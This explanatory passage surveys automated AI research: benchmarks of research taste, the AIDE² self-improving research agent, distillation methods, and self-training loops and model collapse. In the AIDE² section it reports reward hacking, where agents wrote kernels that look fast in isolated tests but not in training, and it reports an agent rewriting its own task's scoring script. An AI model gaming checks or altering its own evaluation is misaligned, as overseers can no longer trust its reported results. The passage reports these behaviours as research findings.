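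A harder test scores whole series of decisions by their results. Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at knowing which results to trust. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model uses that skill once somebody else has chosen the problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always the same one, writes and runs the code, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and training a model to resist hostile prompts, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single chip.

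Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, gave them the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If that attempt needed 20 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. They call this a compute multiplier, though it measures savings in experiment compute, not the training compute in Tom Brown's example.

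GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best expert attempts, by an uncertain margin. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

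The acceleration is in efficiency, not in the quality of the final results. Models now reach the expert's result much sooner, but they do not surpass it by a correspondingly larger margin. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no significant change of pace.

People were also still better at interpreting results. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. The tasks also had unusually quick and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, as often happens in real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, that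 drop could be due to chance.

None of the 540 classified submissions from models contained a new component, meaning one not already in the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no new components, so this result does not prove that models cannot invent. Most of the human submissions, 72%, combined known methods. With forty hours on one chip, combining known methods well may work better than trying new ideas.

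### Choosing the problem

AI does least in deciding what to research and how to judge the results. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and in both of Anthropic's projects with automated researchers, people chose the problem and how to measure success. The few direct tests suggest that people still make these decisions partly because of AI's limitations, not only out of habit.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. The test has only 92 pairs, so 60% is about nine more correct answers than guessing would give. Researchers may also prefer the worse proposal, so a model that disagrees with them could sometimes be right.

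Models did worse on a test of actual work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

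Anthropic thinks models could make a lot of progress without this skill, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

### Improving the research agent itself

In all of these examples, the agents work on a model, a chip or a piece of code, while their own way of doing research stays the same. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system designed to improve how agents do research. It has two loops.

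In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries changes, checks the scores and submits one solution. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and tools of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The new version replaces that one only if it earns a higher grade.

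The grade is the average score of the agent's solutions on data the agent never sees, so the agent cannot raise it by tailoring solutions to the scores it can see. The budget is fixed, so the agent also cannot raise the grade by using a larger one. The language models inside both agents stay the same throughout, and only the harness around them changes.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The table compares the agent before and after the accepted rewrites with one that Weco AI, the company behind the experiment, had developed by hand over two years. Reward hacking here means writing a kernel that looks fast in an isolated test but loses its advantage in real training.

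| Research agent | Average grade | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.703 | 55% |
| After eight days | 0.778 | 32% |
| Built by people over two years | 0.749 | 39% |

The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the inner loop. An earlier version, from step 47, scored higher than the final agent on two of them. The drop in reward hacking is encouraging because the grade did not measure it, but it was tested on only 38 cases. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the seven accepted in this run may have been luck.

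The original agent always built on its best solution so far and got stuck when it could no longer improve that solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also no longer puts its entire history into every prompt, which makes prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for experiments. Other changes had no effect, such as a new rule for avoiding lucky scores, which never altered which solution the agent chose.

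The outer loop also changed how one task was scored. A script had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed, and the rewritten agent included a patch to fix this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour, since the agent repaired a broken test instead of exploiting it. But a loop that can repair its own scoring might also be able to damage it, so people would still need to check such changes.

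During those eight days, Weco's hand-built agent wrote all the rewrites, so the run does not show that a better research agent is better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the hand-built agent in charge of three more. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the hand-built agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. They say it would be too expensive to do enough runs to settle the question.

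## How does distillation turn a costly capability into a cheap one?

The AIDE² agent got better at research while the language models inside it stayed the same, so it has to use its budget of attempts again on every new task. The same is true of amplification in general, which means getting better answers from a fixed model by using more compute on each one, for example through long reasoning, many samples, search or tools. Amplification doesn't change the model's weights, so the next question takes just as much compute.

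In distillation, a laboratory trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be a larger model or the same model given more time, tools or information. This moves some of the teacher's ability into the student's weights. The laboratory spends the teacher's compute once, to generate the training outputs, and after that each answer takes only the student's usual amount of compute.

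### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models usually gives better results than using any one of them, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues wanted to reduce that computation. Rich Caruana and colleagues had already compressed such a collection into a single model, and the 2015 paper introduced a more general way to do it.

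Distillation relies on the teacher model's probabilities, which contain more information than its answer alone. For example, given two pictures of a handwritten 2, the teacher might give the first a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the second the reverse. Both pictures have the same label, but the probabilities also show which 2 looks more like a 3.

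To distill a language model, the training program gives the teacher and the student the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

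KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

= 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.60) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.10)

= 0.593 − 0.220 + 0 = 0.373.

The KL is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. In the simplest version, each token's score changes by the teacher's probability minus the student's, so Canberra's score rises by 0.40, Sydney's falls by 0.40 and Melbourne's doesn't change. Once the student's probabilities reach 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the KL is only 0.027. Ordinary training on the correct answer would lower Melbourne's score as well, although the teacher's probabilities mark it as a plausible mistake.

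This objective is closely related to the pretraining loss. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that replacing the single correct token in that loss with the teacher's probabilities gives the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Training the student cannot change that term, so reducing the loss reduces the KL divergence by the same amount.

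When a teacher is very confident, its small probabilities hardly affect the sum. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften both models' probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a temperature, T:

probability of token i = exp(score i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score j ÷ T).

At T = 2, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. After training, the student goes back to T = 1. If the correct answers are available, a second, usually smaller term in the loss also trains the student to predict them.

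On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after normal training, and a larger one made 67. The small one made 74 errors when trained to match the larger network's softened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes only from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

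"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports distilling ten speech-recognition models into one. A single model trained in the normal way classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and the ten models averaged together classified 61.1%. The distilled model reached 60.8%, so it kept more than 80% of the gain while needing about a tenth of the computation to run.

### Paying once for a majority vote

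The teacher does not have to be a different model. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. A user could ask it each question 15 times and take the more common answer. If every attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, the vote is right whenever at least eight attempts are:

Σ (k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k) = 0.787.

So the vote is right about 79% of the time but uses 15 times as much compute. A laboratory could run the vote on thousands of questions and train the same model to give the winning answer directly. The trained model may approach 79% accuracy in a single call.

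Distillation may also fall short, partly because voting doesn't always improve accuracy. A model that averages 60% may be right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. Voting then raises the first half to 99.6% but lowers the second to 21%, so the average stays at 60%. A student trained on those votes would mostly learn to make the same mistakes more consistently.

Even when the vote works as it should, about a fifth of the student's training answers are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student may average them out and become more accurate than its labels, much as the stronger students in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did better than their teachers. If they follow a pattern, the student will probably learn it. The student may also memorise the training questions without getting better at new ones.

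The last difficulty is that the student can use less computation. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a teacher that writes out its reasoning does far more than a student that has to answer immediately.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of distillation on Llama-2-70B-chat, an openly available model from Meta. In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The paper uses "System 2" for any method in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer. Yu and colleagues had the model apply such methods to questions without known answers, kept the results on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to give those results directly.

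In two of the tasks, the slow method was to rephrase the question first and then answer it.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin is after a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

On the coin task, the student did almost as well as the slow method. On the letters task, it did far better than the slow method, partly because its training answers were chosen by voting over eight attempts. It also seems to have helped that one simple rule solves every question. Without the voting, the student still reached 87.5%. Some of the gain came from practice alone, since training on the model's filtered direct answers gave 69.5%.

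Distillation also worked for judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The slow method scores each reply separately on several criteria and uses five to six times as much compute as an ordinary judgement. The student model distilled from this method needed only four tokens and agreed with people more often than its teacher did.

Yu and colleagues tried to distil mathematical reasoning, but the resulting student did poorly. They had a model solve school word problems step by step, chose final answers by majority vote, and trained the model on those answers without the steps. Only about 57% of the answers were right, which may have contributed to the poor result. But a problem with several steps probably also requires writing down intermediate results, which the student could not do.

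More capable models may need less of this step-by-step reasoning. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) reports that strong reasoning models can solve some hard problems almost as briefly as models that answer at once, while weaker models fail when they must rely on their own reasoning. Distilling the strong models directly into the weak ones often fails too.

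### Training on answers that pass a check

For language models, researchers now use three main variants of distillation, which differ in who writes the text that the student learns from.

| Variant | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Teacher | Each token of an accepted answer | A way to reject bad answers |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for each token | A better teacher, access to its probabilities, and tokens that match |
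| Self-distillation | Student, in the main recent methods | The same model's probabilities when its prompt contains extra information | Useful information and a model able to use it |

Fine-tuning on filtered answers is the simplest method, because it needs only the teacher's text. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) tested whether a model could improve this way without a stronger teacher, tools or reference answers. The experiment started with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, and mathematics, science and coding questions supplied without answers.

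The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. It first guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the solution was correct. Each check ran five times, and Lee and Liang trained the model only on solutions that passed every time. All three checks rely on the model's own judgment, so none of them counts as a verifier.

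Lee and Liang report gains of 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding, but each figure is the sum of the gains on two tests. The average gains per test are 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points. In mathematics, the score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on the HMMT, another competition.

Strict checking made a large difference. In coding, training on unchecked solutions left the model worse than before. In mathematics, the average gain was 8.4 points with strict checking, but 4.9 when the model was just asked, again five times, whether each solution was correct. Strict checks reject many solutions, so they worked best when the model had written several for each question.

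For comparison, Lee and Liang applied the same procedure to every competition problem using the unchanged original model. The procedure takes up to 168 calls per problem, eight to write solutions and 160 to check them.

| Model | Test | One call, original | Up to 168 calls, original | One call, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT | 39.3% | 45.3% | 46.0% |
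| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 42.3% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

The student roughly matched the expensive procedure with a small fraction of the computation, although the larger model kept less than half of the gain on the AIME. Preparing the mathematics data took up to 168 calls for each of about 53,000 questions. Excluding the training run, the student therefore starts to save computation overall after answering about 53,000 questions. It uses one call per question, though that call can still contain thousands of tokens of reasoning. Distillation removed the repeated attempts and checks but kept the written steps, which may be why it worked for mathematics here and not for Yu and colleagues.

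This variant has two main weaknesses. First, if the filter accepts a mistake, the student learns it, and a model that checks its own work may repeatedly accept the same kind of mistake. Second, the student learns only from text that the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a student may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes. The student must then continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. In the worst case, according to Song and Zheng, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

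The student may also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. And each further gain takes more data than the last. A model with eight billion weights scored 60% on the 2024 AIME after Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned it on 400,000 answers from a stronger model. The lab estimates that reaching 70% would take about two million answers.

### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

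On-policy distillation addresses the problem of unfamiliar mistakes. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then reads it and assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The score for a token is

ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).

In the Australian example, the student gets a score of ln(0.20 ÷ 0.60) = −1.10 if it writes "Sydney" and ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = +0.85 if it writes "Canberra". Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and tokens with positive scores more likely. The teacher does not have to write anything, which keeps its share of the compute low.

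An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows how precise this feedback can be. The student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, and it did pure arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the phrases that began this mistake. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was likely given the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score.

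On-policy distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers tested both methods on a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. This comparison assumes that a better teacher model already exists. Someone had to create that teacher, and a laboratory working on the world's most capable model may not have one.

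In on-policy distillation, the teacher can give poor guidance just where the student most needs help. Song and Zheng cite evidence that the more of a mathematical solution the student has written, the less likely the teacher is to finish it correctly. In experiments on distillation during pretraining, stronger teachers helped a student of fixed size and budget only up to a point, and teachers stronger than that made it worse.

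Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found two further problems: the training signal is very uneven from token to token, and the teacher and student may split text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. They improved results by 19.8% over the standard method by scoring several of the teacher's preferred tokens at each position and making some smaller changes. Developers use the method despite these problems. In a related post, Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe on-policy distillation or something close to it.

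Another weakness comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The average score over the student's own choices is the negative of the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights mistakes by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher assigns equally high probabilities to two continuations and a low probability to a third, and two students imitate it imperfectly.

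| | Good token A | Good token B | Bad token C | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that spreads its bets | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Student that mostly picks A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The original KL favours the first student, which covers both good options, while the reverse KL favours the second, which rarely writes anything bad but also rarely writes one of the good options. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the reverse KL makes a student's answers less varied and that its signal becomes unstable when the teacher is uncertain. Less variety could matter for research, where a laboratory may want many different ideas to test.

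On-policy distillation also gives a student little direct help with good tokens that it almost never writes. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, so that the student has at least some chance of writing those tokens.

### Using one model as both teacher and student

Self-distillation lets a model learn without a better teacher. A model can often recognise a mistake once it has seen the result, even if it could not have avoided it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called SDPO. The model attempts a problem and receives an error message, a failed test result or, if one exists, another attempt that succeeded. The same model then rereads its original attempt with this information in the prompt. Its new token probabilities serve as the teacher's, and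 training moves the model towards giving them without the extra information.

In one example, the model wrote a short program that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. With that feedback in its prompt, the model gave a much lower probability to the part of the code that included n, while the probabilities for the rest barely changed.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every token in an attempt the same credit. On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final result. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with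 SDPO than with GRPO.

The programming result has a serious weakness. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the model was trained and tested on the same problems, with only some of the test cases held back. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside and trained the model for longer.

| Change on unseen problems, in points | SDPO | GRPO |
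|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-8B still gained about 23 points with SDPO on its training problems, so the model seems largely to have learned those particular problems. In science, models trained with SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on new questions from their training subject. But training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average scores in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised them slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found little such damage on general tests after the programming runs.

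Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method, OPSD, in which the teacher sees a worked solution. The teacher reasons at length before answering, and the student does not. Training raised the average score of the student, Qwen3-8B, in its quick mode on three mathematics competitions from 19.3% to 33.1%. Removing the worked solution from the teacher's prompt raised the average further, to 44.6%. When the teacher kept the solution but did not reason at length, the gain almost disappeared.

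So the student had learned from the teacher's reasoning, not from the extra information. But students of reasoning teachers also needed more compute per answer. Their answers were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, because they had started to reason at length in the mode meant for quick answers. This is a reason to measure the length of a student's answers as well as their accuracy.

These tests covered two methods and models of up to 14 billion weights. SDPO's advantage grew with model size in the original experiments, so larger models may make better use of the extra information. For now, the evidence for self-distillation is much weaker than it first appeared.

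### A skill in the weights or a skill on demand

A skill in the weights takes little compute to use and is available in every call, including the many calls an agent makes during a research project. Amplification, however, can work on a new kind of problem without any training, and it cannot damage the model's other skills. It also gives some indication of which answers to trust. A vote of 15 to 0 deserves more confidence than a vote of 8 to 7, and a proof checker can confirm a particular proof. A student that gives only the winning answer loses that information, though training it on the share of votes, similar to the method of Hinton and colleagues, might preserve some of it.

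A laboratory can amplify a model, distil the result and then amplify the student, although whether this keeps working over many rounds is a separate question. For a task that comes up only a few times, distillation may never save enough to justify preparing the data.

In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues compared methods on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, taking each problem separately and allowing up to 2,750 attempts at it. Independent attempts found a solution 41.5% of the time. Keeping the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt did no better, at 35.6%, possibly because the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the oldest feedback was dropped. Training the feedback into the weights with SDPO raised the figure to 53.2%. The objection about reused problems does not apply here, since the aim was to solve these particular problems. SDPO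 also solved one problem that neither of the other methods did, first succeeding on attempt 321.

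## Can a model keep improving by learning from its own output?

Once a laboratory has distilled the results of an expensive procedure into a model, it can run the same procedure on the improved model and distil again. If Amp(M) stands for the answers that a model M gives with extra compute or help, the loop has five steps:

1. Start with a model M and a supply of questions.
2. Amplify: answer the questions with Amp(M), for example by searching, voting or splitting each question into parts.
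3. Check: discard the answers that fail a test, if a test exists.
4. Distil: train M to give the remaining answers directly.
5. Return to step 2 with the new M, and with harder questions if the old ones have become easy.

Under ideal conditions, the gains build up quickly. In the earlier example, a vote over 15 attempts raised the model's success rate from 60% to 79%. If the student kept all of that gain and its attempts were again independent, a second vote would raise the rate to 99.4%. Losses would build up in the same way. On the questions where voting cut the success rate from 40% to 21%, a second round would cut it to 0.6%.

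A model can improve by learning from its own output if the laboratory uses a verifier, a program that recognises correct answers, and trains only on the answers that pass. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, 15 attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.95% of the time. Even at 5%, they will do so more than half of the time. Training can therefore move the model towards the right answer even when it usually gives a wrong one, because the verifier adds information the model did not have about which of its answers are correct.

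### Three early versions of the loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore many continuations, which gave better move probabilities than the network's initial estimates. Training then adjusted the network to match the improved probabilities and to predict the actual winner. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program had a perfect verifier for each game's result. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

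Many questions have no such rules. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person answers a question with the model's help. The person can split a hard question into easier ones, give those to the model and combine the results. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer, so the person can give it larger pieces next time.

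Christiano and colleagues compare this method to AlphaGo Zero and related methods, except that it uses no external reward. In their tests on algorithmic tasks, it learned complex behaviour efficiently. Because it has no such reward, a mistake in one piece can pass into the combined answer and then into the model.

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied the loop to written reasoning. The model is given a few worked examples and reasons through new questions step by step. If the final answer is correct, the reasoning goes into the training set. If it is wrong, the model is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Training on both kinds of solution produces the model for the next round. The method needs questions with known answers, but it does not need worked solutions to those questions, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) points out.

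STaR works only if the first model already does better than chance. GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem, because a guess is right half the time and so a lot of bad reasoning passes the answer check.

### Which checks work best

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can decide which outputs to keep, from the most reliable to the least.

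| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies to few tasks |
| Running the output | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass the tests |
| Learned judges | Reward models, a language model as judge | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to exploitation |
| Self-assessment | The model's confidence, agreement among its answers | Tends to repeat the model's own mistakes |

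They found that the strongest demonstrated improvements follow this ranking of signals, though they describe the pattern as qualitative, not as a measured law. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on the top two kinds of signal. The effect of the check's quality is hard to separate from the nature of the task. Mathematics and programming may suit self-training partly because a computer can generate endless practice problems for them. There is no verifier for choosing what to research.

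In one experiment in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round led them to make substantive changes again. Self-assessment can also do harm because, according to another study in the survey, a reward based on the model's confidence gives too much credit to confident mistakes, which makes them more likely.

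A model can improve without an external verifier, as Lee and Liang's did by filtering solutions with its own judgement. Even a sound verifier does not guarantee a stable loop. Chen and colleagues describe a coding model whose success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero, although real tests supplied the reward.

### Success with arithmetic

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with 14 million weights, on two million sums with correct answers. They then had it answer 50,000 sums one digit longer than any it had trained on, trained it on those uncorrected answers together with the earlier data, and repeated the process with sums another digit longer.

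The headline result, progress from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, combines two experiments. The model that reached 100 digits started from sums of up to 16 digits, wrote its numbers backwards (ones digit first), and needed no filter. Backwards addition is easier for a language model because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry.

In ordinary notation, the model started from 10-digit sums and its performance collapsed within ten rounds. It typically got long sums wrong by leaving out digits, so Lee and colleagues began discarding answers that were too short compared with the longest in the batch. With this filter, the model still scored above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

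Multiplication needed a stricter filter. After seven rounds without filtering, a model that began with numbers of up to five digits got only 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right. Lee and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. In one early test, this raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31% to 93.3%. With this filter and the length filter combined, the model was nearly perfect at nine-digit multiplication by round 31. With a better schedule of problems, it reached ten digits in 19 rounds, partly because a model that has learned longer problems can often handle bigger increases in length.

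Filtering matters so much because errors accumulate from round to round. If each of the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, the model would end at 43% accuracy. Backwards addition did not need a filter because nearly all of the model's answers were right.

Neither filter can verify that a particular answer is correct, but both add information that a single copy of the model lacks. The length filter uses people's knowledge that longer problems have longer answers, and the vote relies on separately trained copies making different mistakes. People also chose the order of difficulty, and the original correct sums stayed in the training data throughout. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve problems much harder than those it was first trained on when the task follows one fixed rule, but most research tasks don't follow one.

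### Success with a reward from outside

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, used larger models and more varied problems. Each round begins with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which moves the model's weights a little. RISE then creates a teacher by moving the weights further in the same direction:

teacher's weights = old weights + β × (new weights − old weights), with β greater than 1.

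If a weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 and β is 1.2, the teacher's weight is 0.62. The model learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, then the next round begins. A second version of RISE extends the change in the model's output probabilities instead of its weights. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, using the better version of RISE for each model.

| Model | At the start | Reinforcement learning only | RISE |
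|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| OLMo3-7B | 27.7% | 47.6% | 56.4% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and RISE took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to run. But its additional gain came from distillation. When Li and colleagues used the teacher itself as the next model, Qwen3-8B scored 60.3%, hardly better than with reinforcement learning alone.

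They also tried removing the reward, so that each round continued a change produced only by self-distillation. Within 60 steps, the model's score on a standard mathematics test fell to 2.4%, and its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. The reward had steered the changes towards correct answers. Without it, each round amplified the previous round's change, whether or not that change had improved the model.

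Even with a reward, the safe step gets smaller as the model improves. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the change in weights after 50 training steps raised the score on a mathematics competition by 7.3 points, but doing the same after 100 steps lowered it by 15 points. RISE therefore reduces β during training. Each model made only one pass through its training problems, so the results do not show how long the gains could continue.

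### Model collapse

But a model gets worse when it learns from its own text with little or no selection. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare patterns they had learned and eventually degenerate, a process known as model collapse.

A model's output can omit rare facts by chance alone. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand texts for its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those texts cannot recover the fact, and each further round may lose other rare facts.

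The early experiments mostly used small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable ones, the openly available OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each round, a model wrote a billion tokens of text, either from nothing or by continuing the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and was then pretrained further on that text.

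After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%. The larger model's had fallen from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. The losses were small, but no condition produced a gain.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. They had the smaller model write three times as much text and sorted it into thirds by perplexity. Training on the middle third left the average unchanged at 59.9% after one round, and the other thirds lowered it slightly. This filter is a form of self-assessment, and surprising text is not necessarily wrong. As a control, they trained the same model on a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of its normal training. This raised its score to 60.6%, so the problem was the generated text rather than the extra training.

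The successful and unsuccessful experiments differ mainly in whether the training data was better than the model's usual output. The OLMo-2 models learned from typical samples of their own writing, with no signal of which were good. In the multiplication experiment, voting selected answers that were far more accurate than average, and in RISE a checkable reward also favored better answers. The most convincing comparisons are within a single experiment, where the model and task stayed the same but removing the filter or the reward led to collapse instead of improvement.

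Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement probably succeeds because people design procedures that bring in outside intelligence. They did not test such a procedure, but the other experiments support this conclusion. Chen and colleagues reach a similar view. They expect a fully closed loop to degrade, but note that no laboratory has to run one. Real data, tests and tools can supply fresh information, and nobody yet knows how little of it is enough.

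### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

A verifier can only select from answers that the model produces. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches a model anything new, or only makes it give its best existing answers more often. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with a probability p of success on each attempt,

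pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose training changes a model's chances on two problems as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

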